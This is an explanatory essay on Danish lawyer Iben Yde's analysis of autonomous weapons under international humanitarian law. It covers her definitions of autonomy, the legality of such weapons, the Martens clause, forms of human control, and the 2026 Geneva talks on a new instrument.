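# Iben Yde on the law of military AI and autonomous weapons

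## Who Iben Yde is and what she means by an autonomous weapon

Iben Yde is a Danish lawyer who works on the law of armed conflict and new military technology, especially weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. She is known mainly for her doctoral thesis, in which she concluded that such weapons are not illegal in themselves, and for *Autonome våbensystemer i danske våbenscreeninger* ("Autonomous weapon systems in Danish weapons reviews", 2021), a study of how Denmark should examine these weapons before it buys or uses them.

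Yde was born in 1981, took a law degree and then wrote her doctorate in international law at Aarhus University. The thesis came after 2013, the year Human Rights Watch stepped up its campaign against "killer robots". She already worked at Defence Command Denmark, the headquarters of the armed forces, when the university announced the thesis in its *Researcher*, under the headline that war robots are not illegal. By 2019 she was a former military legal adviser at Defence Command and an assistant professor at the Royal Danish Defence College, according to the author note to Schack and Yde (2019), *Den analoge folkeret udfordres af digital cyberkrig*, an article on drones, cyberwar and military AI. She held the same rank in August 2023, when she published a paper on electronic warfare. She also led the college's Center for Operational International Law, which trains Danish military personnel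 in the law. By November 2024, according to a biography from Røde Kors (2024), the Danish Red Cross, she had joined Rethink Advisory and was advising public and private bodies on the responsible use of AI, mostly in the military and security sectors. The biography also lists three international missions.

Yde has spent much of her career inside or close to the Danish armed forces, but her publications are not Danish government policy. The editors of the 2021 study state in their foreword that the analysis is independent and does not express the views of the government, the military or any other authority. *Elektronisk krigsførelse i folkeretligt perspektiv*, Graff and Yde's paper on electronic warfare, carries a similar notice. The state does fund the research project behind both publications. According to the University of Copenhagen's project page, *International Law & Military Operations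 (InterMil)*, the grant is 1.8 million kroner a year for five years, under the defence budget, and the university's rules on independent research govern the work. The 2021 study also went through external peer review.

### The law she applies

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight, including which weapons and methods they may use. These limits are technology-neutral, so they apply to drones as well as rifles. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty added to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets out the main rules on attacks and weapons. Denmark joined it in 1982.

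Most of the argument over autonomous weapons concerns three of its rules, here called the attack rules.

- **Distinction** is the duty to tell fighters and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former.
- **Proportionality** is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful.
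- **Precautions** are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. This is called a weapons review. Unlike most of the Protocol, it applies in peacetime, since that is when states usually buy weapons. The negotiators could not agree on an international body to monitor new weapons, so they compromised by having each state review its own. In *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, a short memo that accompanied the 2021 study, Yde noted that the review mattered all the more because no rule of international law explicitly banned or restricted AI and autonomy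 in weapons.

### Selecting and engaging

Yde defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it. Her definition follows a 2012 Pentagon directive and is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Denmark had no official definition in 2021. The glossary of the Danish military manual contained one, but Yde set it aside because it differed too much from how other international lawyers used the term.

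She is also relaxed about how precisely autonomous weapons are defined. Treaty negotiators need a sharp definition if they want to ban a class of weapon, but weapons reviewers don't, because Article 36 covers every new weapon whatever its type. Yde worries instead that loose talk had spoiled the debate, which in its early years revolved around Terminator-like robots killing at will.

Yde's definition concerns only what she calls the critical functions, which are selecting targets and engaging them. Navigation and movement do not count. A drone that flies itself across a front line but waits for an operator's permission to fire is therefore not an autonomous weapon, while a gun fixed to a deck may well be one if it selects and engages targets without a human. The definition is limited to these functions because the attack rules govern what a force attacks and how, so those are the functions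 where the absence of a human raises a legal question.

The other feature is the timing of human involvement. A weapon can be autonomous even though people design it, program it and switch it on. Only a human's part in carrying out the attack itself, including the final choice of target, affects whether the weapon counts as autonomous. No weapon is therefore autonomous in every respect, so some writers prefer to speak of weapons "with autonomous functions". Yde's own thesis title uses the phrase "weapons systems with autonomous attack capabilities".

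### Two dimensions of autonomy

The definition separates weapons that need a human during the attack from those that do not, but it does not indicate how sophisticated a weapon is. Yde therefore measures autonomy along two dimensions and insists that an assessment consider both.

One is the command relationship, meaning the human's place in the decision to attack. Military writers describe it with a metaphor from the American strategist John Boyd, who pictured decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until an operator approves. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can do everything itself, but an operator supervises and can interrupt it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation.

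The other dimension is the complexity of the machine's decision process. Yde reports two views of it. A 2016 NATO report by Scharre and Williams distinguishes automated functions, which run on a fixed set of inputs, rules and outputs, from autonomous ones, which may involve problem-solving, learning and adapting to the unexpected. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey regards autonomy as merely an advanced form of automation. Yde follows Sharkey in placing both on one sliding scale, which rises from automatic to automated to fully autonomous systems, and she concedes that nobody can draw clean lines between the steps. She also repeats his warning about words such as "understand". A machine that "understands" its commander's intent has been given a desired end state, such as control of the air over a defined area, that a person has translated into code.

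Her examples show that a weapon can score very high on one dimension and very low on the other. A pressure-triggered landmine explodes when something heavy enough, such as an armoured vehicle, presses on it. No human takes part in the attack, so the mine scores as high as any weapon could on the command dimension. But its decision process, if it can be called that, is a mechanical reaction to a single input.

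Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, is higher on the scale of complexity, and Yde calls it automated. It must distinguish real threats, typically missiles or surface vessels, from harmless objects. It does so by applying fixed "if a, then b" rules to measurements such as an object's speed and angle of approach. The gun has several options where the mine has one, but its programmers set all of them in advance, and anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.

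### Why rules are readable and learning is not

Artificial intelligence would move a weapon further up the scale of complexity, and Yde distinguishes two AI techniques. In rule-based AI, programmers write out what the system should do in each situation. Her example is route planning. The method could in principle handle any task, but harder tasks need more rules and exceptions. In a changing environment, the set of rules soon becomes enormous, and still no one can be sure that it covers every case.

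In machine learning, an algorithm works out its own method from examples instead of following rules that people have written. Developers who want software to recognise tanks collect a large set of images, label each with what it shows, and let the algorithm find patterns that connect image to label. The software may then identify tanks consistently, but nobody can tell exactly which features of the picture it associates with "tank". They might be features of the vehicle or of the background. Too few training images, or blurred ones, make the result worse. Yde still thinks that, under the right conditions, machine learning could make weapons and estimates of civilian harm far more precise.

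Rule-based and machine-learning weapons differ legally in what a reviewer can inspect. Anyone with access to a rule-based program can see how it works, so a weapon that uses one to pick targets is relatively predictable. A machine-learning system is a black box, meaning that an observer can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Schack and Yde had made the same contrast in 2019 between existing weapons, whose programming was reasonably predictable, and future ones, whose workings would be almost impossible to see. They pointed out that those workings may determine whether the machine treats a person as a combatant or a civilian. The opacity also makes it harder for an operator to supervise the system and step in before it makes a mistake.

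The contrast is a little too neat, as Yde acknowledges in places. She cites experts who doubt that every so-called black box is one, since a system can be hard to explain simply because many ordinary parts interact. Her distinction between automated and autonomous systems also needs some correction. She writes that an automated system, unlike an autonomous one, always gives the same output for a given input, but a trained network can do that too if engineers have frozen its settings. Any randomness in the machine should trouble a lawyer less than the fact that nobody can work out the network's output beforehand by reading its program.

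She expects real weapons to combine the techniques, using machine learning to recognise objects and written rules to fix which kinds of object the weapon may attack. This makes the decision to attack only partly readable. A rule that permits attacks on tanks is clear, but its reliability depends on the machine-learning system correctly judging that the object ahead is a tank, and people cannot read how it makes that judgement.

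### Does the definition hold up?

Yde's definition of an autonomous weapon is broad enough to include a landmine, which might make it seem useless for discussing AI. She also seems to use the term inconsistently, since she wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced autonomous weapons then in use had a fairly low degree of autonomy in their decision process and were properly regarded as automated.

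A weapon can be both "autonomous" and "automated" because the two words describe different dimensions. "Autonomous", in the definition, refers to the command relationship and means that the weapon can complete an attack without a human. "Automated" refers to the decision process and means that the weapon follows fixed rules. Any weapon that meets the definition deserves particular care, and the complexity of its decisions helps to show what kind of risk a state is taking on. A weapon is not unlawful just because it meets the definition or makes complex decisions. Yde's rule of thumb is that the higher a weapon's combined autonomy on the two dimensions, the more problematic it will typically be.

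That rule holds less well for simple weapons. Anti-personnel mines make no real decisions, yet she lists them among the weapons that treaties restrict or ban. A mine endangers civilians because it is too simple to tell them from soldiers, and a weapon with a more complex decision process might do better.

Yde and the sources related to her work also use the terms inconsistently. She calls the landmine "automatic" when she introduces it and "automated" a page later. Aarhus University's account of her thesis describes the weapons then in use as "not yet autonomous" because people still steered or supervised them, a distinction based on command rather than complexity. *In, On, or Out of the Loop?*, the Centre for Military Studies' summary of a 2017 report from which Yde took much of her scale, classifies weapons that Denmark and allied states already own as automatic, automated or autonomous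 according to how sophisticated their reactions are. Readers therefore need to check which dimension a writer means when calling a weapon autonomous.

### Weapons in the field, 2025–2026

News of what armies now use calls for the same caution, because autonomous weapons are old if the test is whether a human is absent. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, traces them back more than 80 years to the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on submarines and was first used against German U-boats in 1943. Fleming calls such weapons "first-wave" systems. The torpedo would fall somewhere near the lower end of Yde's scale.

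Newer weapons have become more autonomous, at least in the command dimension. Two years after Yde's study, the Centre for Military Studies' *International Humanitarian Law and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* still described lethal weapons that act without human intervention or oversight as under development. The French institute Ifri, in *Armes autonomes, un sursaut contre les "robots tueurs"?*, now describes a rapid rise of AI-driven weapons that can select and strike a target without direct human intervention.

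Much of the pressure to develop autonomous drones comes from Ukraine. *Droner, krigen i Ukraine og fremtidens krigsførelse*, from the Centre for Military Studies, explains that jamming works very well against drones that an operator steers by radio. Militaries hope that autonomous drones will cope better, and they also hope for speed and, eventually, cheap swarms. It is harder to say how much of this has reached the front. In *Dronerne er her allerede*, published in the Danish newspaper B.T. in October 2026, Andersen (2026) reported that a senior Ukrainian official had confirmed to the paper that work was under way on what the headline called the next, wild phase of drone warfare. That does not show that units have it.

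A drone that loses its radio link and finishes the attack alone no longer has a human in the loop. Whether it is still "automated" in Yde's sense depends on how its software works, and calling it "AI-driven" does not settle that. Her 2021 verdict still fits a drone that follows fixed rules towards a target an operator marked before the link failed. It does not fit a drone that finds its own target using a model trained on images, because that choice rests on patterns no reviewer can read.

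## The doctoral thesis: are autonomous weapons illegal?

In her doctoral thesis, *The Legal Implications of Weapons Systems with Autonomous Attack Capabilities*, Yde examined how the law of armed conflict applies when people have less influence over which targets a weapon selects and engages. She dates the thesis to 2016. Aarhus University announced it on 17 January 2017, after she had defended it. Her committee included William Boothby, a weapons law specialist whose textbook she later drew on.

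Yde concluded that autonomous weapons are not illegal in themselves. But she told Aarhus University that their use would be illegal in a number of situations, because the technology was not advanced enough to meet the rules on selecting and engaging targets. She said the law therefore currently required human control over such weapons.

Yde returned to the question in the 2021 study, which sets out the legal steps behind this conclusion. She wrote it about five years after the thesis, where she may have argued individual points differently.

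### An illegal weapon or an illegal use

Yde's argument depends on the distinction between an illegal weapon and the illegal use of a lawful one. A weapon is illegal in itself only if a specific rule bans it, or if every possible use of it would break one of the general rules on weapons. States have banned poison gas, for example, so a soldier who uses it breaks the law even if every victim is an enemy fighter. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even when a soldier breaks the law by shooting a civilian with it.

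Specific bans and restrictions go back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which dealt with explosive projectiles. By 2021 they covered 15 types of weapon, including chemical and biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Autonomous weapons had no specific rule but were still subject to the law, because the International Court of Justice had held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the established principles apply to all weapons, past, present and future. Yde notes that many states have endorsed that statement for autonomous weapons in the United Nations expert group on them.

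There are three general rules. The first bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and the second bans weapons that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. Both concern the harm a weapon does, so compliance depends mainly on the munition. An explosive charge wounds in the same way whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The third rule bans indiscriminate weapons, those that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. Yde expects this rule to matter most for autonomous weapons, because it concerns precision and the ability to recognise a lawful target.

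Citing the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, Yde writes that the ban on indiscriminate weapons covers only weapons that, because of their characteristics, no one can use in line with distinction under any circumstances. A single autonomous weapon with one lawful use would therefore disprove the claim that the whole class is illegal under this ban. Yde thinks a force may lawfully leave an autonomous weapon to complete an attack unsupervised if the situation around the target cannot change between activation and engagement, and if the weapon can identify the target with sufficient certainty. She considers such cases relatively rare, and likelier when the target is an object with distinctive features, such as a military vehicle, than when it is a person.

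The argument is valid, but it proves less than the university's headline suggests. Yde's definition includes ship-defence guns such as Phalanx, so it is easy to find a weapon in the class with a lawful use. Her opponents mostly have other weapons in mind, and Yde attributes much of the disagreement to this. She points out that recognising targets already stored in a database is a fairly simple task for software, while a weapon that searches for targets no person has approved must determine their status, which is difficult. Showing that the first kind of weapon can be lawful therefore does little to show whether the second can be.

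The conclusion also does not show that any particular model is legal. An autonomous weapon could still be so unreliable that it counts as indiscriminate. The phrase "under any circumstances", read literally, also makes the test easy to pass, since even a very crude weapon might be safe to fire at a warship alone on the open sea. Yde partly closes this loophole elsewhere in the study by tying the ban to a weapon's design purpose, so that a weapon built to strike indiscriminately is illegal even if someone can imagine a harmless place to use it.

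### The case that they are illegal

Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Aarhus University, they argued that international law requires humans to control the selection of targets, and that letting a machine decide to kill is immoral and hard to reconcile with human dignity.

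Schack and Yde trace the legal argument to the states that wrote the rules, which assumed that a human would control every weapon. Critics infer that a weapon which excludes human judgement cannot comply with those rules, and add that it makes responsibility for mistakes hard to assign. The text of Additional Protocol I gives them some support, because it addresses its main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon also plans and decides. The wording shows that some person must answer for the attack, which is a weaker requirement than a person choosing each target.

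Yde replied that there was "currently no legal basis for simply declaring" autonomous weapons illegal. She accepted that opponents had valid moral and political arguments, but complained that the discussion often became "a muddled mishmash between politics, law, morality and ethics". She wanted people to discuss when, and within what limits, using these weapons is acceptable.

Yde rejects the campaigners' legal case but still holds, for a different reason, that the law requires human control. She sees control as a means of complying with the attack rules, necessary because machines cannot yet make the judgements those rules usually require. In 2021 she did not rule out that advances in AI would one day let computers make these judgements, which would reduce the legal need for control. The campaigners treat human control over killing as a requirement in itself. Their dignity argument in particular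 would still apply however much the technology improved, because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

This dispute is about whether dignity is only a moral consideration or also part of the law that decides whether a weapon is legal, so better engineering will not settle it. One possible legal basis for the dignity argument is human rights law, which protects life and bans degrading treatment. Yde sets it aside for weapons intended for armed conflict because she considers its role in regulating attacks there extremely limited. It would matter more if police used such weapons. The other possible basis is the Martens clause.

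### Humanity and public conscience

The Martens clause first appeared in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1899, and states have repeated it in many weapons treaties since. For cases that treaties do not cover, it refers to established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Nobody seriously doubts that the clause is part of international humanitarian law, but its effect is disputed.

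On the narrow reading, the Martens Clause is a reminder that customary rules continue to apply where treaties are silent. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a weapon could be illegal because it offends them. Yde attributes the narrow reading to the United States and several legal scholars. She quotes one of them, Yoram Dinstein, who accepts that the principles of humanity and public conscience may explain how the law evolved but holds that "they do not directly affect the legality of weapons". She attributes the broad reading to the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, which has repeatedly used the clause to argue that autonomous weapons are, or ought to count as, illegal.

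Yde mostly reports this dispute rather than arguing it out, but her conclusions imply that she accepts the narrow reading. She finds autonomous weapons lawful in themselves, which requires either that reading or denying that public conscience condemns them, and she gives no sign of denying it. She still thinks States may choose to consider ethics when they examine a weapon, and that they should always consider it when deciding whether a new weapon needs new rules.

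The broad reading is hard to apply in practice because someone has to establish what the public conscience dictates. Opinion polls, campaigns and government speeches are possible evidence, but there is no agreed method for turning them into a legal rule. The narrow reading treats the clause only as a reminder that custom binds states, which makes its words about humanity and conscience redundant. A middle position would use those words to interpret unclear rules, for instance in favour of protecting civilians, but not to ban a weapon outright.

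The Danish military manual of 2016 takes no explicit position on the Martens clause and does not mention it when describing Denmark's obligations on weapons and weapons reviews. Yde concludes that, all else being equal, this must mean Denmark gives the clause no independent weight in judging whether a weapon is legal, and so sides with the United States.

This argument has some force. The manual describes in some detail which rules a Danish review should take into account, so an omission there is more significant than one in a general text. If the government thought public conscience could make a weapon illegal, we would expect the manual to include it among those rules.

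Still, the inference is weaker than she makes it sound. The manual sets out the rules for Danish forces to follow on international operations, and its drafters had little reason to settle a scholarly dispute about the sources of law. They may have left the clause out because Denmark had not decided its position. Yde's observation also concerns only the passages on weapons, so a mention of the clause elsewhere in the manual would count against her reading. By her own account, the manual contains nothing on autonomous weapons apart from a glossary entry, yet she does not conclude from this that Denmark sees no legal problem with them.

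The Martens clause is in the first article of Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires Denmark to test new weapons against the whole Protocol. A Danish reviewer therefore cannot treat the clause as irrelevant just because the manual omits it, but could still read it narrowly. The safer conclusion is that Denmark had not publicly committed itself to the broad reading.

### From an early decision to an elastic phrase

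If existing law does not ban autonomous weapons, any general ban has to come from new law. Yde told Aarhus University in 2017 that politicians should take up the question early, because the financial and political interests would grow and make regulation harder. Arms manufacturers had a stake, and so did armed forces, since the weapons could keep soldiers out of danger and eventually save a great deal on personnel. She called progress on the weapons almost unstoppable and thought it was fastest in the air and under water, where there are fewer obstacles than on land. She asked for clear international rules, which need not mean a ban.

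By 2019 Yde was less hopeful about the timing of regulation. She and Schack wrote that it was not imminent and that states showed little willingness to compromise. They described the argument over whether autonomous weapons were lawful as rather fruitless, and welcomed a shift towards the more constructive question of what counts as effective or meaningful human control. This was a small change for Yde, who had already preferred to discuss limits on use in 2017 and whose thesis had given an answer on legality.

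The same article describes an earlier debate over armed drones, in which many critics asked whether the weapons were legal and whether states should ban them. By 2019 there was broad agreement that a drone was a weapon like any other, and lawyers had moved on to more specific questions, such as what a small country like Denmark must do to verify targets once drones let it watch them for long periods. The debate over autonomous weapons may not follow the same path, because the drones of 2019 were under direct human control, so accepting them did not require anyone to give up the assumption on which the rules rest.

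By 2021 "meaningful human control" had become the central phrase in the UN expert group, whose members agreed that autonomous weapons must always be subject to some form of human control. The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement". Yde observed that the exact meaning of both phrases was unclear, and that this probably explained their success. Both sound positive and are flexible enough for governments with different aims to accept. For this point she cites *Det retlige perspektiv* ("The legal perspective"), a chapter she published with Nørgaard in 2018.

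The observation fits poorly with the optimism of 2019. States can endorse meaningful human control whether they want an operator to approve every strike or think careful programming beforehand is enough. Yde does find a principle common to these views, that human judgement must play a part to the extent that compliance with the attack rules requires it. But this adds little to the rules themselves, since a government convinced that its weapon can comply alone could accept the principle and conclude that it needs no further control. Yde does see one advantage in the phrase, which is that it let states discuss what people must do without first agreeing on a technical definition of an autonomous weapon.

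### Geneva, November 2026

States came closer to new rules on 21 November 2026, at a Geneva review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that so far has five protocols, each on particular weapons. As AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the 128 parties agreed to begin the "elaboration" of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Most states favoured a legally binding agreement. The United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant to restrict themselves, and any decision needed consensus.

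Magnus Løvold, who runs a newsletter on the laws of war and sharply criticises the outcome, followed the drafting closely. He reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts had rival wordings. During the night between Friday and Saturday, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

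Whether this is progress depends on the point of comparison. Løvold faults the conference for failing to launch treaty negotiations and for leaving either power able to veto binding rules later. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Compared with 2019, when Schack and Yde saw no regulation in prospect, states now at least have a joint drafting task and a timetable, though they have not decided whether the text will be binding.

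The outcome fits Yde's 2017 warning that delay would make regulation harder, since the reluctant states are ones that have the weapons. But delay may not be the cause. Russia and the United States may have resisted binding rules for strategic reasons that were just as strong ten years earlier, when the consensus rule would also have given them a veto. The night's drafting illustrates her point about elastic language. Governments could agree on "elaborate" and "instrument" because neither word committed them to a treaty.

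The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it does not forbid but states can regulate, The New Indian Express reported. Yde's thesis centres on a similar distinction. An instrument based on it could ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit the rest. A binding ban that went further than existing law would make some weapons illegal in themselves for the states that joined, and her conclusion would no longer hold for those weapons.

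Denmark is a party to the convention and did not block the decision, but the consensus does not show whether its diplomats wanted binding rules. Its earlier record gives little indication either, since Denmark joined the ban on cluster munitions but, as Yde notes, had not ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 2021. The Geneva decision did not change the law, and Additional Protocol I binds Denmark whatever the drafters produce. Until a new instrument changes the law, Danish lawyers must judge each autonomous weapon under the existing rules, mainly through weapons reviews.

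## An attack with an autonomous weapon: civilians, human control and responsibility

Most of the legal difficulty with autonomous weapons arises in particular attacks. In one of Yde's examples, an insurgent group sets up its operational headquarters in a civilian building. While the group works there, the building is a military objective and planners may choose it as a target. Between the planning and the strike, the group leaves for a better location. The building is then no longer a military objective, because the group has stopped using it, and nobody may attack it.

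Additional Protocol I also counts an object as a military objective because of its location or intended future use, so Yde must be assuming in this example that the insurgents do not plan to return. Most of the Protocol applies only to wars between states, but an attacker's duties against insurgents come mainly from customary law, which contains much the same rules on attacks.

A cruise missile could hit the same empty building, but autonomy makes the problem worse because the user knows less about the strike. Yde relies on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) wrote for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). It explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, because the weapon reacts to what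 its sensors detect.

### Recognising a lawful target

If people have already approved the building and put it on a target list, the weapon only has to match what it detects against the list. Otherwise, the weapon must determine the building's status itself, which is much harder.

A sensor can recognise a tank by its features, but the headquarters looks like any other house and is a lawful target only because of what people do inside. Boulanin and colleagues make the general point that a target profile based on heat, weight, shape or similar measurements is not enough on its own, because a person or object can gain or lose protection while those measurements stay the same.

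People are even harder to classify. In a war between regular armies, uniforms usually show who is a soldier. Yde points out that such wars have become rarer and that in other conflicts an attacker often has to judge a person's status from behaviour. Weaker parties may deliberately make this difficult by fighting without uniforms or using civilians as shields. She cites the lawyer Robin Geiss, who considers these violations a structural feature of modern asymmetric wars. A person's status can also change within seconds, when a fighter surrenders or a civilian picks up a weapon and joins the fighting. Human soldiers also misjudge status, so the difficulty alone does not show that a machine would do worse.

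### Weighing civilian deaths

Suppose the insurgents are still in the building and a family lives next door. Someone must compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage. According to Yde, there is no generally accepted figure for tolerable losses and no formula for the advantage an attack will bring, so programmers have no standard to code. The Danish military manual accepts foreseeable accidental harm unless it is clearly out of proportion to the direct advantage expected, which leaves the judgement to whoever applies the rule. She concludes that people must make this comparison for now, unless a state is prepared to set acceptable casualty numbers for individual targets and attacks and program them into the weapon.

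A computer could easily apply such a limit once it had an estimate of how many civilians were at risk. But the limit is only right while the target keeps the value that the planners gave it. If they accepted three civilian deaths to destroy a working headquarters, that number becomes far too high once the insurgents leave. A limit of zero would avoid the need to weigh civilian deaths against the target's value, but the weapon would still have to detect every civilian in danger, and it would have to forgo many attacks that the law permits.

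Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts accept statistical tools as an aid in deciding whether civilian harm is excessive, but deny that a calculation can replace that decision. On that view, a commander may use software to estimate the harm but must still decide whether it is excessive.

### Calling off the attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack matters most once the insurgents have gone. Yde sees two ways to fulfil it. Either the weapon detects the change and adjusts, or an operator monitors the attack throughout and can step in. In 2021 she thought it hardly realistic to expect a weapon to handle changes that affected a target's status or the proportionality assessment, which left monitoring by an operator as the remaining option.

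How long the operator must be ready depends on when the attack begins, and lawyers disagree about that. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in its area who fits its target profile, even if its sensors have not found them yet. On their view, a drone that circles over a town for six hours before striking has been attacking the whole time. This reading protects civilians better and gives commanders a reason to keep such missions short.

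According to Yde, the legal challenges generally grow as the weapon's decision process becomes more autonomous and its surroundings more complex. Surroundings are complex if they contain many people and objects, or if they change quickly. If they change little, planners can determine the status of targets and the expected harm in advance.

As with landmines, the part of the rule about decision autonomy fits simple weapons less well. A simple weapon would destroy the vacated headquarters, while one with a more complex decision process might detect that nobody had gone in or out all day.

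### Unpredictability and the duty to verify

An operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has trouble judging beforehand whether an attack with it will be lawful. The Protocol does not state how predictable a weapon must be, but Yde finds an indirect limit in its rules on doubt. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, or whether an object normally put to civilian use is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is civilian and not attack. They must also do everything feasible to verify the target and the expected accidental harm. This is a duty of effort, so whether a mistaken attack breaches it depends on whether the attackers acted in good faith and with due care on the information available at the time.

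Yde concludes from this that people may use an autonomous weapon only where the operator knows it well enough to be convinced that it can identify and attack lawful targets with sufficient certainty in the actual circumstances. This test relies heavily on the requirement of due care, because people can easily become convinced. An operator who has watched a weapon succeed in fifty desert exercises may feel sure, without good reason, that it will work in a city. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the specific environment, which puts more emphasis on the grounds for the operator's belief.

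Reliability alone does not meet this requirement. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines reliability as how often a system fails, and predictability as how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A weapon that always finds and destroys its assigned building could still destroy one that the insurgents had abandoned. Even a weapon that follows fixed rules has unpredictable consequences in this sense, because they depend on what is happening around the target when the weapon strikes.

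### Three forms of control

Human control can reduce this uncertainty. Yde takes over a division into three forms from Boulanin and colleagues:

- **Limits on the weapon's use** restrict which types of target it may attack, how long it stays active and how large an area it covers.
- **Limits on the environment** keep the weapon away from places with many civilians, or keep civilians away from the weapon.
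- **Supervision during the attack** lets an operator approve the final target, or watch the weapon and intervene.

In the headquarters case, a short activation time would help more than any other limit on use. If the weapon strikes ten minutes after someone has checked the building, the insurgents have had little time to move. The ICRC (2022) proposes limiting the types of target, for example to objects that are military objectives by nature. A house that serves as a headquarters is a military objective only by use, so that limit would forbid the attack even while the insurgents were still inside. It would remove much of the problem, but it would also rule out a target that international humanitarian law otherwise allows.

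Limits on the environment work best at sea and in the air, where a force can declare an exclusion zone and enforce it against civilian ships and aircraft. On land, a force can put up barriers and warning signs, as armies already do around some minefields. Few attackers could do this around a house in a town held by insurgents. Boulanin and colleagues add that clearing an area does not release anyone from making the judgements the attack rules require.

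The third form of control is supervision. Yde expects some form of human control during the attack to be necessary in most cases, because modern battlefields usually change too much for anyone to rely on assessments made beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues consider supervision, or even an operator's approval of each strike, likely to be needed in all circumstances when the targets are people, but think the other two forms of control might be enough in some narrow cases when the targets are objects.

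In Yde's view, planning is also a form of control, since people can decide in advance where, against what and under which conditions a force may use the weapon. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* (2024), an Amsterdam doctoral thesis, develops this idea for field commanders and provides flowcharts for using such weapons lawfully. A good plan would include a last check on the headquarters before launch. If the insurgents leave after that check, only the weapon or a supervisor can prevent the strike.

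### When supervision is real

An operator in front of a screen does not necessarily control the weapon. Yde adopts three conditions for human control from the ICRC. The operator must have an adequate picture of the situation and enough time to consider what to do and act. There must also be a working way to stop the weapon.

Yde describes how a weapon can fail these conditions. It may choose targets so fast that no human could process the data behind the choice. Or the screen may be so badly designed that the operator cannot find the necessary information. In the headquarters case, the operator would need up-to-date intelligence about the insurgents' movements as well as a view of the roof, since a camera pointed at an empty building may show nothing unusual.

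A weapon can still lack real human control when an operator approves every strike. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if operators merely accept whatever the software proposes, the weapon is really an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. They also note that people generally perform better when operating a system than when watching it, because staying attentive for long periods is hard. The ICRC also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to a "moral buffer", the distance people feel from a decision when a machine stands between them and its effects. It therefore considers supervision an absolute minimum and "no panacea".

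Given Schack and Yde's warning about opaque systems, a possible fourth condition is that the operator understands the weapon. An operator may see the street clearly but not know that the software is about to classify a delivery van as a military vehicle.

The requirement for a way to stop the weapon also conflicts with a main military reason for wanting autonomy, which is that a drone can continue its attack after jamming has cut the radio link. No operator can then call off the strike or send new information. Yde mentions fail-safe mechanisms, which make a weapon react safely to particular malfunctions, and mechanisms that make it request permission or further instructions in special situations. A drone that aborts whenever it loses contact would be safer for civilians, but jamming could then stop its attack. Where supervision is impossible, the other two forms of control have to be correspondingly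 stricter.

### What better AI could solve

In 2021, Yde did not rule out that advances in AI might overcome these problems, perhaps in the near future. AI has become far more capable since then, so her view of what weapons could realistically do may no longer hold in 2026.

The rapid spread of AI-driven weapons that Ifri describes shows that armed forces want them, but not how often the weapons mistake civilians for fighters or whether they can detect that a headquarters has moved. Trials in realistic surroundings would be stronger evidence if they compared a weapon's mistakes with those of trained soldiers who had the same information.

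Better AI would also help with some of these problems more than others. Judging a person's status from behaviour largely means recognising patterns and context, and machines might well match or surpass soldiers at that. The vacated headquarters is partly a problem of missing information. A weapon that has lost contact with its own side, and whose sensors cannot detect what is inside the building, may have no way to find out that the insurgents have left, however capable its AI.

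Unpredictability may even increase. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) still names algorithmic learning as a cause of unpredictable behaviour in these weapons. It cites the American lawyer Rebecca Crootof, who argues that more complex autonomous weapons are more likely to behave in unforeseen ways. Her claim is an argument about complexity rather than a measurement of current systems, but it suggests that a weapon could become better at judging targets without its behaviour becoming easier for its operator to predict.

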